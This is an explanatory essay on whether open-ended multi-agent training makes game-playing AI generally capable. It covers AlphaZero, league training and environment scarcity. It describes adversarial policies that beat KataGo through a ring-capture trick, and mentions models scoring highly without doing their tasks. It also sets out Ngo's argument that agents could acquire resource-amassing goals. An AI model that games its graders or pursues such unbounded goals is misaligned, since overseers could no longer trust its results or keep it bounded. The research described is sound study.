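# Whether open-ended multi-agent training removes the capability limits of narrow game-playing AI systems

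## The claim and the background it needs

Open-ended multi-agent training places an AI agent, a program that acts and learns from the results, among other agents on tasks that keep changing. The tasks may change because the other agents are also learning or because a program generates new ones. The method is partly a response to the game-playing systems of the 2010s, which could beat the best humans at one game but do nothing else. Some researchers attribute this limit to how the systems were trained, and think the same kind of learner should become general if it trains among other learners with no final task to master. Some writers add that such an agent might also come to pursue broader goals than anyone trained it for.

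Most of the evidence on both points comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning behind those game-playing systems.

### Reinforcement learning in one small game

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a score. Its environment is everything it acts on and gets observations and rewards from during training. In noughts and crosses, the agent's observation is the board, and its action is to mark an empty square. The opponent replies, the agent observes the board again, and play continues until somebody has three in a row or the board is full. The agent then receives a number, called the reward. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, gives the usual choice of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. One complete game is an episode, and each new episode starts from an empty board.

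The agent learns a policy, a rule that turns observations into actions. Often the rule gives a probability for each possible action, which Plaat writes as π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. The state is the full situation of the environment. The agent observes all of it in noughts and crosses, where the whole board is visible, but only part of it in poker, where the opponent's cards are hidden.

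Training is the repeated adjustment of the policy. This is easy to see in a machine that Donald Michie and Roger Chambers built in 1961, because it had no computer. It used 304 matchboxes, one for each board position it might face, leaving out rotations and mirror images. Each box held coloured beads, and each colour stood for a square. To make a move, an operator found the box for the current position, shook it, and played the square whose colour rolled to the front. After a win, the operator returned each played bead to its box with three more of the same colour. After a draw, the operator added only one more. After a loss, the operator kept the played beads out. Moves played in wins therefore became more likely, and moves played in losses became less likely. The beads in the boxes are the policy, and changing them after each game is the training. Michie played the machine using the best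 possible strategy, against which nobody can do better than draw, and after about twenty games it was drawing consistently.

The machine received no signal showing which of its moves had been the mistake. A loss counted against every move in the game, including the sound ones, and it took many games to separate the good moves from the bad. Because shaking made the bead come out at random, the machine sometimes tried moves that had so far done less well, and some of those might turn out to be better. Plaat compares the problem to moving into a new neighbourhood, finding a route to the supermarket, and then choosing whether to keep using it or spend some time looking for a shorter one.

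Chess and Go have too many positions for each to have its own matchbox, so modern systems use a neural network instead. This is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes in a position and outputs probabilities for moves. Changing the weights to improve the output for one position also changes the outputs for similar positions, so the network can respond sensibly to positions that were not in its training. Researchers call this generalisation, but the word can mislead, because a Go network that handles unfamiliar Go positions has generalised only within Go. The claim is about generality in a broader sense, which is competence across many different tasks, including tasks that were absent from training.

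In many environments rewards arrive along the way and not only at the end. The agent then trains to make a sum as large as possible:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. In board games γ is normally 1, so a win fifty moves away counts in full. With γ at 0.9, a reward fifty steps later counts for about half of one per cent of its full value. In a task made of separate episodes, the sum stops when the episode ends.

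### Self-play

An agent that learns a game by playing it needs an opponent, as Michie's machine needed Michie, and the choice of opponent determines much of what it can learn. It learns to punish blunders when the opponent is weak. Against a far stronger opponent it always loses, so the reward is −1 whatever it tries and gives it no guidance. Self-play avoids this problem by pairing the agent with copies or earlier versions of itself. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) explain in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* that the agent then always has a partner of suitable difficulty, and that it keeps learning to exploit its own errors and so to correct them. However, an agent that practises only against its latest version may forget how to beat an older one, so successful versions of self-play generally keep a large and varied stock of past opponents.

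AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, is a clear example of the loop, though it doesn't use a stock of old opponents. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it was trained. Its network started with random weights, so its first games were close to random play. Before each move, the program searched through simulated continuations, using the network to decide which were worth following. This search produced better-informed move probabilities than the network did alone. The program chose moves for both sides this way until the game ended. Training then adjusted the weights to bring the network's forecast of the result, v, closer to the actual result, z, by reducing the error (z − v)², and to bring its move probabilities closer to those from the search. The adjusted network played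 the next games. The program was given the rules of chess but no other knowledge of the game. After four hours of training, with thousands of specialised chips generating the games, it was outperforming Stockfish, a champion chess program.

Self-play is the simplest case of training with co-players, meaning any other agents taking part in the same task. For any one learner, its co-players are part of the environment. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) states this formally, showing that the other players' actions can count as part of the rule that takes the environment from one state to the next. If the co-players are also learning, that rule changes during training without any engineer changing it.

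### The game-playing systems

Even the most recent systems that people have in mind when they talk about narrowness are about seven years old.

TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro completed at IBM in 1992, played backgammon at the level of a world-class tournament player. Leibo and colleagues describe it as the first program to compete with human experts at the game and as an early example of self-play.

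DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one in March 2016. Specialists had thought such a result was at least ten years away. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, by three games to none. Plaat notes that this version still combined reinforcement learning with supervised learning from examples in human games.

AlphaZero trained without records of human games and learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. In a hundred games of chess against Stockfish, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

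AlphaStar, also from DeepMind, played the real-time strategy video game StarCraft and in 2018 won test matches against some of the best human players. OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. Stooke and colleagues list it with AlphaGo and AlphaStar among the agents that played competitively against top professionals.

AlphaZero was a general algorithm in the sense that the same code and nearly the same settings served for all three games. But Silver and colleagues "trained a separate instance of AlphaZero for each game", so the chess player could not play Go. Each trained player was a narrow system, one that performs well only on the task, or the few tasks, it trained on. According to Stooke and colleagues, such agents were commonly narrow. Maps, starting positions and opponents could vary between training and testing, but the goal of the game had to stay the same,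 and the agent could fail completely if it changed.

A system that plays one game superbly carries little of that skill over to the next. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, offered an explanation in a 2022 interview with Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. He said that a system can manage in a narrow domain with memorised rules of thumb or information stored in its weights, but that it needs more than memory to handle a wide range of environments or to work with very little data.

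### The four premises

The claim that open-ended multi-agent training would overcome this narrowness, and would change what agents want as well, breaks into four premises:

1. The training environment sets a ceiling on a narrow system's ability.
2. Learners that interact keep creating new tasks for one another.
3. Training on an unending supply of tasks yields general ability.
4. Agents trained in this way come to pursue broader goals, perhaps unbounded ones.

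An unbounded goal, such as collecting as much as possible, can never be fully satisfied because more is always better. Winning a game is a bounded goal.

The ideas of a capability ceiling and of self-made tasks both come from Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind. They ask the reader to imagine somebody alone at a Go board, placing black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The solution is to line the edge of the board with stones, and a player who has found it has nothing more to learn. Adding a second player who places white stones turns the pastime into Go. On this view, a solitary learner keeps improving only as long as somebody keeps building it new environments, which is slow work. Interacting learners might build these environments themselves, and Leibo and colleagues call the resulting sequence of challenges an autocurriculum. They offer this as a hypothesis about something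 multi-agent systems "sometimes" do.

"Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents", by Stooke and colleagues in DeepMind's Open-Ended Learning Team, is the best-known defence of the idea that endless tasks lead to general ability. The team trained agents in XLand, a simulated world that can express a vast number of multiplayer games. The tasks came partly from co-players and partly from a generator that adjusted the games to the agent's progress.

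The main source for the premise about goals is *Multi-agent safety* (2020), in which Ngo supposes that very capable AI might arise from agents competing and cooperating in rich simulated worlds. Ngo argues that such agents could then acquire lasting motivations, such as amassing resources, because these had been useful throughout training. Ngo calls this route to capable AI "fairly plausible" and presents the motivations as a danger to plan for, without predicting that every agent trained this way will have them.

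These people do not all defend the whole chain, and they don't need to, because each premise can be true while the next is false. Environments may well limit agents' capabilities even if interacting learners soon stop presenting each other with new challenges. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses, for example, draw every game and have nothing left to learn from each other. Even endless new challenges might not produce general ability, since two chess programs could keep finding new openings for centuries and still be useless at draughts. And an agent that could do any task might still aim only to finish its current one.

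Endless tasks don't have to come from competition between agents, since engineers could write a generator that supplies them to an agent training alone. If that agent developed general ability, the result would support the third premise without affecting the second.

The fourth premise concerns what an agent aims at, which is different from its general ability. AlphaZero's strength at chess gives no reason to think that it aims at anything beyond the game, if it has aims at all. An agent's aims also can't be inferred from its reward alone. Suppose an agent is rewarded for gathering food in a simulated world where others are gathering too. It might come to aim at food, at having more than its neighbours, or at controlling the places where food grows. In training, these aims could all produce much the same behaviour and score. The agent's behaviour would reveal which aim it had only later,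 in a situation where there was plenty of food for everyone, or where it could gain control and food didn't matter.

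## How a training environment limits a game-playing system

The first premise is that a training environment limits a narrow system's ability. It can do so in three ways. The best players may have nothing more to learn from the game. The game may contain situations that rarely come up in training, so the policy has had almost no practice in them. Or the agent's observations, actions and reward may give it no way to attempt any other task. These limits have different remedies. A bigger board gives a perfect player something new to learn, but it doesn't help a chess program that cannot take a Go position as input.

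### Running out of things to learn

Hex is a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped grid, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. It suits experiments because the board size is easy to change and because a program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to nine by nine, so researchers can measure a learner against perfect play. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks with the AlphaZero method on boards from three by three to nine by nine. The networks ranged in size from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons.

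Jones measured skill on the Elo scale used in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins, and set perfect play at zero. Each network began with random moves, improved, and then levelled off. On every board, the best networks levelled off at about zero, on a par with MoHex. Longer training would not have improved these networks, because they already played about perfectly.

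Each step up in Hex board size multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by about seven. The largest board needed more than a hundred thousand times as much as the smallest, though it still took under three hours on one graphics card. A larger board therefore delays the point at which a system can no longer improve, but even a perfect player has learned only Hex. The lone player surrounding territory on a Go board reaches that point much sooner.

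AlphaZero and OpenAI Five still had plenty to learn about their own games, so running out of things to learn can't explain why they were useless at everything else. After OpenAI Five had finished training, OpenAI trained a second agent from scratch on the final version of its Dota 2 environment. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the new agent was winning over 98% of its games against the old one, and was still improving, when training stopped. There is more to learn even about Go on a nine-by-nine board. KataGo, an open-source program far stronger than any human player, has a published collection of analysed openings for that board. According to *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026), the latest version of the collection holds about 70% more data than the one before. Most of the openings that looked like draws still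 do, but the evaluations of some other moves have changed a lot.

### Situations that training seldom reaches

KataGo learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for KataGo's weaknesses by training a second program, an adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. Like any other player, it could only place a stone or pass.

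The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. With a hand-written rule against passing early, KataGo won all of the next thousand games.

The team then trained another adversary against the patched program. This one gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captures the ring. It won 97.3% of a thousand games against unpatched KataGo, which made about 4,000 search steps before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at this setting. With ten million steps, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of fifty games. It typically estimated its chance of winning at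 above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

The adversary plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it, but its trick is easy to learn. A Go expert on the team studied its games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The trick worked even when the bot started with nine extra stones, enough for a human professional to expect to beat anyone.

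David Wu, who develops KataGo, wrote in the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later work on these attacks, that rings are rare in self-play, so the network gets too little data to learn how to handle them. In an earlier discussion of the essay *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu suggested that the network may instead count the empty points around a group of stones with a simple method that works in more than 99.9% of cases, which leaves little pressure to learn a better one. Wu was more than 70% confident that this explanation was roughly right.

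Making rings more common in training protected KataGo against the original ring adversary, but not against a retrained version of it. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started about one self-play game in 1,250 from a position with a ring on the board. By May 2023, the adversary could not win any of fifty games, even against a KataGo limited to 32 search steps a move. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of its games against KataGo at about 4,000 steps a move, using a slightly different version of the same trick.

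Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested more thorough repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). By May 2024 KataGo had received more than twice as much training on rings, but a new adversary still won 56% of games at over 65,000 steps a move. Another adversary exploited a weakness unrelated to rings. It set up positions in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and could not recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 version, although KataGo did better when it searched longer.

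For nine rounds, the team also trained an adversary to beat KataGo and then KataGo to beat the adversary. The final KataGo lost only a few per cent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation used for the defence, beat it in 81% of games at 512 search steps a move, but in only 4% at about 4,000. Finally, the team replaced KataGo's type of network, which combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board, with a transformer, the type used in language models. The transformer lost 78% of its games to an adversary trained to beat it, which is evidence against the old type of network being the cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play itself is a likely cause, because an opponent that chooses moves in the same way gives a system little incentive to explore, but they can't rule out a weakness of neural networks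 in general.

Rings are legal positions that KataGo's network can take as input, and novices can easily learn to handle them. KataGo's weakness against them comes from the games it happened to play in training. Yet fixing the weakness proved harder than Wu's explanation might suggest, because KataGo learned to handle the rings it trained on but stayed weak against slightly different ones. Tseng and colleagues still think that training on enough attacks might work, and each fix did make the next attack harder to develop. In open-ended training, too, new situations remove this limit only to the extent that the learner applies what it learned in one situation to the next.

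Like KataGo, ELF OpenGo is a very strong Go program that was trained with the AlphaZero method and has odd gaps in its skill. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) mentions that ELF OpenGo often mishandled ladders, a pattern that Go teachers show to beginners.

### Atari games made easier

Video games for the Atari 2600 console show the same problem in a simpler form. Researchers commonly train a separate agent on each game, and the best methods now outscore humans on all of the standard set. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) made the games easier and measured how the scores changed. The games' code is proprietary, so they changed values in the console's memory while a game was running. In their version of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road,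 all the cars stand still. Their version of Kangaroo removes the monkeys that attack the player and the coconuts they throw.

Agents trained to play Pong, a simple form of table tennis, can do worse when the game is made easier. The computer's paddle moves up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height. Agents had learned to play by watching that paddle. When researchers made it stand still after each return, the agents' scores fell. In ordinary Pong, an agent that follows the ball and one that follows the paddle make much the same moves, so researchers could not have used ordinary Pong to tell which one the training had produced.

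To check that the new versions were easier, the team recruited about 130 people online without selecting for skill at video games. Each person practised one game for ten to fifteen minutes, played it for another fifteen, and then played the altered version for fifteen. People did better on the altered version in thirteen of the fifteen games, slightly worse in one, and clearly worse in another, a rearranged Pac-Man maze. The agents had trained on 200 million frames of the original game and had no practice on the altered one. Among the agents that learn from the raw picture, IMPALA's performance fell least, but it still fell by more than half in ten of the fifteen games.

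Those fifteen games are not a fair sample. The team chose them partly because most agents did badly on the altered versions, so ten out of fifteen overstates how often a simplification causes trouble. On a wider set of about thirty variations, IMPALA still scored above expert humans on average. The people also had a lifetime of experience outside the game, so they didn't have to learn from Freeway that a parked car is harmless. Some of the difference also comes from the agent's design, which affects whether it takes a shortcut that the environment allows. Agents that received a list of the objects on the screen instead of the raw picture generally coped better, and one type lost less than 30% in nine of the fifteen games.

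To look for gaps of this kind, OpenAI let anyone play against OpenAI Five online for four days in April 2019, after the system had beaten the reigning Dota 2 world champions 2–0. Berner and colleagues report that it won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. Twenty-nine teams beat it, in 42 games altogether. Its wins include 3,140 games that the human side abandoned. Excluding those games, it won about 99% of the rest.

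That is a much better record than KataGo's against its adversaries, and varied training may be part of the reason. OpenAI had randomised the heroes (the characters that players control) and the items they bought, and a fifth of the training games were against older versions of the agent. But the public matches were also an easier test, because people playing for four days might well miss a weakness that a program built to find one would discover. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for about three years before Wang and colleagues trained their adversaries, and as far as the team knows, nobody had exploited the ring.

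### Tasks outside the agent's inputs and actions

OpenAI Five mastered a reduced version of Dota 2. Players normally choose among 117 heroes, but OpenAI Five's games allowed only 17. OpenAI also removed the items that let one player control several units at once, because supporting them would have complicated the system. Hand-written scripts, not the learned policy, controlled the order in which heroes bought items and the movements of the courier, a unit that carries purchases to them. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which describes a system for games of the same type, treats the small pool of heroes as the main restriction and develops training methods for a larger one.

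More training would have overcome some of these restrictions on OpenAI Five. An agent can practise with an unfamiliar hero once engineers add it to the game. But more training could not have taught OpenAI Five to steer the courier, because its policy had no action for doing so.

Only engineers could give the agent new inputs and actions. Dota 2's publisher kept changing the game while OpenAI kept adding features, and either kind of change could alter the network's required inputs or outputs. The team developed a method, which they called surgery, for rebuilding the network around its old weights so that it kept its skill. They used it more than twenty times in ten months. They estimate that starting again after each change would have stretched the project from ten months to forty.

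### AlphaZero's algorithm and AlphaZero's players

AlphaZero is hard to classify as simply narrow, because one algorithm produced separate specialists for chess, shogi and Go. All three were strong. Silver and colleagues report that the shogi player won 90 games out of 100 against Elmo, the champion shogi program, and that the Go player won 60 out of 100 against AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program that had trained for three days.

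Each game needed its own encoding, which the engineers derived from the rules. They represented the board as a stack of grids and the possible moves in a similar way. The input to a chess network is therefore a stack of eight-by-eight grids that show where the kings, pawns and other pieces stand. A Go position has 361 points and only one kind of piece, so a chess network can't accept it as input.

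The trained players were narrow, but the algorithm was general, at least across two-player board games with known rules, no hidden information and a clear result. Plaat suggests that the network structure all three players shared may also be general in some way. Blüml and colleagues treat generality as two separate goals for the field, an algorithm that can learn many tasks and a trained agent that copes when its own task changes.

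AlphaZero gives the first premise some good support. The learner stayed the same, but the skill it acquired changed with the environment. The result leaves open whether a single player could have learned all three games, and whether that would have helped it with a fourth, a question researchers have since tested on language models.

### Easy paths and hard paths

If an agent's skills come from its environment, general intelligence may require a suitable environment as well as a capable learner. In a 2020 essay on how rare such environments might be, Richard Ngo imagined a network that would be generally intelligent if it had the right weights. Training changes the weights in small steps, each of which usually improves the score a little. For training to find the right weights, general agents should score much better than specialists in that environment. They should also be reachable through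 small improvements, because otherwise training can get stuck at a specialist that no small change makes better.

Many environments meet both conditions if the easy-paths hypothesis is true, but few do if the hard-paths hypothesis is true, even among those made up of many separate tasks. In the hard-paths case, training will usually produce only a collection of narrow skills unless the environment has some special feature. Ngo's suggestions for such a feature include competition and cooperation among many learning agents, realistic simulation and particular kinds of human feedback. Open-ended multi-agent training is therefore most important if the hard-paths hypothesis is true, because there is less reason to add other learners if nearly any rich environment would do.

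Ngo argues for hard paths mainly from the history of the field. People once thought that chess would require general intelligence. Programs then mastered chess, Go and StarCraft, but each program was a specialist. Training rewards a network for doing well on its task, and networks are very good at learning to do that. Ngo writes that anyone who now believes they have found a task that requires general intelligence should ask how their position differs from that of earlier researchers who believed the same about their own tasks.

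Existing game-playing systems show that strong play in a complicated game isn't enough to produce general capability. They provide less evidence about how often training environments let agents succeed without it. Chess, Go and StarCraft all have fixed rules and a single aim, and an agent in any of them gains nothing from knowing how to do anything else. We can therefore infer little from these games about an environment that rewards a wide range of skills.

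Human evolution shows that an environment can produce general intelligence without being designed to, but not that such environments are common. Ngo supports this with an anthropic argument, meaning one that takes account of the fact that only certain observers can exist to ask the question. Any creatures who wonder how common these environments are must have evolved in such an environment, whether one in a billion leads to general intelligence or half of them do.

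To get round the anthropic problem, Ngo proposes a thought experiment about other animals. He imagines giving a species as many neurons as humans have, without adding size, weight or energy use, then letting its brain evolve for about a hundred million years while its body stays the same. He expects that most species would become cleverer in ways that suited their own lives but would never develop science or advanced mathematics. Many are too solitary to gain much from language, and many lack limbs that can handle complicated tools. Ngo admits that the thought experiment doesn't fully escape the anthropic problem, because other animals share a long evolutionary history with us, and an artificial environment might lack some of what that history gave them. He is very uncertain, but thinks hard paths are plausible enough to expect general AI later than he otherwise would.

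Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, objected that a shortage of environments wasn't the bottleneck. Nobody had failed at Go because they lacked a program that implemented the rules. Researchers struggled with Montezuma's Revenge, a notoriously difficult Atari game, and more Atari games wouldn't have helped them. OpenAI had trained GPT-3, its new language model, without completing one pass through the text it had collected. Gwern thought few researchers would say they had solved every available environment.

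Ngo replied that this was not very useful evidence. Progress on Go and Atari may depend on computing power and better algorithms, but he was asking whether different environments would bring researchers much closer to general intelligence. As a test, he suggested asking whether researchers would know what to train on if they had ten thousand times more computing power and the algorithms of ten years later. He granted that his case was much weaker for 2020 than for the decades ahead. They were largely answering different questions, since Gwern was explaining what limited scores on existing tasks, while Ngo was asking what sort of agent those tasks would produce even if they were all solved.

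GPT-3 was a more serious problem for the hard-paths view, because it had learned only to predict text and yet could do many different things with language. Rohin Shah, who summarised the essay for a newsletter on AI alignment, wrote that GPT-3 had made him think designing a suitable environment might not be so hard. Ngo agreed that it had moved him in the same direction, but he still doubted that GPT-3 could reason, and thought progress from training on language alone might level off before a model learned to. Another participant argued that a better kind of network trained on the same text would succeed where GPT-3 had not.

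In Ngo's terms, GPT-3 showed that at least one fairly easy path existed, but it is less clear whether it showed that there are many. Written language is an unusual and perhaps unique training ground, because it records people doing nearly everything that people do, and AI researchers could use it without having to design it.

### The shortage of tasks for language models

Since then, developers have added reinforcement learning to text prediction, and they now buy environments. Barber and Denain, in an early 2026 article for the research institute Epoch AI, explain that the model gets a task and a set of actions, such as running code or clicking buttons in a copy of a spreadsheet program. An automatic grader scores its attempts, and training makes the successful strategies more likely. OpenAI began by training a model called o1 on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers,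 and the tasks have since spread to office work.

Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people at AI developers and at companies that build environments, and concluded that making good tasks had become a key bottleneck. A task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. The hardest part is maintaining quality as the number of tasks grows, because models find ways to get a high score without doing the task.

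The shortage of environments is partly the Hex problem again. This kind of training compares several attempts at the same task, and if all of them succeed or all of them fail, the comparison can't separate better strategies from worse ones. One person Barber and Denain consulted suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time, so a model that keeps improving uses up its tasks. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* adds that existing tests for such agents contain between a few dozen and a few hundred hand-written tasks, which is enough to measure a model but far too few to train one. Mechanize's *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* similarly argues for a dramatic increase in the number of environments, and points out that nobody had to write the text for pretraining specially. Mechanize and some of the people Barber and Denain consulted sell environments, so they have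 an interest in calling them scarce.

Spending suggests that computing power still matters more than environments. Anthropic had reportedly discussed paying over $1 billion for environments in a year, while Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, credit the major recent gains in ability to the growing use of computation in reinforcement learning. This only partly supports Gwern's view, because the computation has to go into attempts at some task, and Barber and Denain warn that much of it would be wasted without good tasks.

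By July 2026, the number of environments was becoming less of a problem. In *Echoverse*, a Microsoft report on agents that operate computer applications, Pandya, Gupta and colleagues (2026) note that programs can now generate environments in bulk. They argue that the bottleneck is now what each environment contains, including how much of a real application's behaviour it reproduces and whether it exercises the particular steps the agent gets wrong. KataGo's developers had faced a similar problem because they had millions of games but too few of the right kind.

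Ngo's broader worry about environments looks stronger now than it did in 2020, but the market for environments is not conclusive evidence of how common easy paths are. If a handful of environments were enough to make a model good at everything, developers would have little reason to pay for a new one for each type of office work. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but carry over less well to other abilities. However, developers may be buying practice in the work their customers will pay for, which they would want even if skills carried over quite well.

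## How interacting agents create new tasks for one another

The second premise is that interacting learners keep creating new tasks for one another. Leibo and colleagues offer this as a possible answer to what they call the "problem problem", the difficulty of producing enough interesting environments for learners such as their lone Go player.

Researchers can keep a single agent learning by building richer worlds, with mazes and rough ground, but each one takes about as much work as designing a video game. Developers who buy tasks for language models still face the same difficulty.

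Leibo and colleagues suggest that living things kept facing new challenges without a designer because one species' innovation changes the conditions that others must adapt to. For example, early photosynthesising organisms put most of the oxygen into the atmosphere, and everything that depends on oxygen evolved afterwards. Opponents in Go have a similar effect on a small scale. White's stones block Black's territory, so when White improves, Black has something new to learn.

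### Challenges from rivals and from within a group

Suppose two agents are playing a video game and one switches from defending to attacking. This changes the other agent's best reply, and that agent has to learn the long series of small movements needed to carry it out. Once it has, attacking may no longer work as well, and the first agent may switch again. Each switch is one of the challenges that make up an autocurriculum. Leibo and colleagues define a challenge as a change in how well a policy does compared with its alternatives.

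An agent in this position tries new things without setting time aside for exploring. It keeps doing whatever earns the most reward, but the other agent keeps changing what that is, which leads it into unfamiliar situations. In Plaat's neighbourhood example, this is like someone repeatedly closing the usual road to the supermarket.

Some challenges come from rivals. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of cheetahs and their prey. As cheetahs evolved to run faster, evolution favoured faster prey, which in turn favoured faster cheetahs. Rivals can also create challenges by crowding. Leibo and colleagues describe a training method in which successful groups of agents grow in number. Because food and other resources are limited, a strategy that worked well for a few agents works less well for many. This pushes the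 agents out of mediocre solutions where single-agent training methods get stuck.

Other challenges come from within a group. When herders share a pasture, each gains by grazing more animals, and no herder can save the grass by holding back alone. The group may solve this by punishing anyone who overgrazes. But punishing people takes effort, and everyone would prefer somebody else to do it, so the group must then get its members to share the work. If it hires watchmen, it needs a way to check on them. Leibo and colleagues think that these problems might keep producing larger ones indefinitely. The evidence from simulations covers only the first step. In one experiment they cite, some agents learned to punish others for taking too much of a shared resource, and the group began to cooperate.

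### Going in circles

In rock-paper-scissors, an agent learns to play paper against an opponent that plays rock, the opponent learns to respond with scissors, and the agent then learns to play rock. The agents can keep learning this way indefinitely, but they only relearn the same three moves.

This can be hard to notice during training. Suppose a laboratory trains policy A, then trains B to beat A and C to beat B. Each new policy wins 70% of its games against its predecessor, but A also wins 70% of its games against C. Each policy then wins 70% of its games against one of the other two and loses 70% against the other, while its games against itself count as even.

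| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| B | 70% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| C | 30% | 70% | 50% | 50% |

Each new policy beat the one before it, but A, B and C all have the same average score. Training a new policy to beat C may produce A again.

Most games mix this kind of circling with real improvement. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, proved that the two can always be separated in games where both players have the same options and one player's gain is the other's loss. They measure the result between two policies, v and w, by how far v's chance of winning is above one half:

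φ(v, w) = P(v beats w) − ½

So φ(B, A) is 0.2 in the example. The game splits into two parts:

φ(v, w) = [f(v) − f(w)] + c(v, w)

Here f is a rating, and the difference between two ratings is the transitive part. In this part, if B is better than A and C is better than B, then C is better than A by the sum of the two differences. The remainder, c, is the cyclic part, in which each policy's wins and losses cancel out over all opponents. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) proves that the two parts can be found by setting each policy's rating to its average result against all policies. All three ratings in the example are zero, so that game is entirely cyclic.

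Now suppose B beats A 80% of the time, C beats B 80% of the time, and A and C are evenly matched. Their average win rates are 40%, 50% and 60%, which give ratings of −0.1, 0 and 0.1, so each policy is better overall than the last. On ratings alone C should beat A 70% of the time, but the cyclic part favours A by 20 percentage points and makes them even. Someone who compared each new policy only with its predecessor would see clear wins both in this game and in the purely cyclic one.

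Self-play in its simplest form compares a policy only with its latest version and assumes that a policy that beats this version also beats the earlier ones. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that this assumption fails in games with a large cyclic part. They tested it in two games where players divide limited resources and almost any division loses to some other. Methods that trained a varied population of agents did far better than self-play.

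Chess and Go have a large transitive part, which helps explain why self-play works so well in them. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the number of cycles among policies of about equal skill. The shape is narrow at the bottom, where policies lose to nearly everything, wide in the middle, and narrow again towards perfect play. They found this shape in all nine games they examined.

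The middle can be extremely wide. Before the result of a game of Go is settled, the players can place stones in so many ways that each can in effect send the other a message of at least 1,000 bits. Czarnecki and colleagues imagine policies that use these messages to identify themselves, then win or lose on purpose according to a list of who should beat whom. The list can be circular, so Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies. Even noughts and crosses allows any pattern of wins and losses among 47 policies. Nobody trying to win would play like this, but the proof shows how many ways policies can form cycles.

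An agent that drops an old strategy may be improving rather than cycling through the same strategies. Leibo and colleagues note that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard sequences of moves from human Go and later abandoned some of them for new variations. The chess openings AlphaZero played most often also changed during training. Presumably both programs had found better moves.

### Training against a population

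The usual remedy for cycling is to train against a pool of past opponents. In the purely cyclic example, A scores 70% against C but only 50% against a pool of all three policies, so training against the pool does not favor a return to A. Only a policy that does better against the pool as a whole counts as progress.

Beating every policy in the pool is a reliable sign of progress only if the pool is large enough. Czarnecki and colleagues show this with a simplified game whose policies fall into layers. Every policy in a higher layer beats every policy in a lower one, and cycles occur only within a layer. A new policy can beat every member of a small pool and still belong to the same layer, but a policy that beats a pool containing the whole layer must come from a higher one.

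AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, is the best-known example of this remedy. StarCraft players build armies from many kinds of unit, each strong against some kinds and weak against others. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), even training against a mixture of all previous versions didn't produce strong enough agents. The team therefore added agents that looked for weaknesses in the others and attacked them repeatedly, so that the others could practise defending against those attacks.

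In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues call the resulting population a league. It had three main agents, one for each race in the game. They trained against themselves and past players, most often those that beat them. Three "main exploiters" played only against the current main agents, while six "league exploiters" played against all past players to find weaknesses shared by the whole league. The exploiters didn't need to be good all-round players, and the team periodically reset them so that they would find different strategies. All twelve agents regularly added copies of themselves to the league, which grew to almost 900 players over 44 days. The final main agents ranked above 99.8% of ranked human players.

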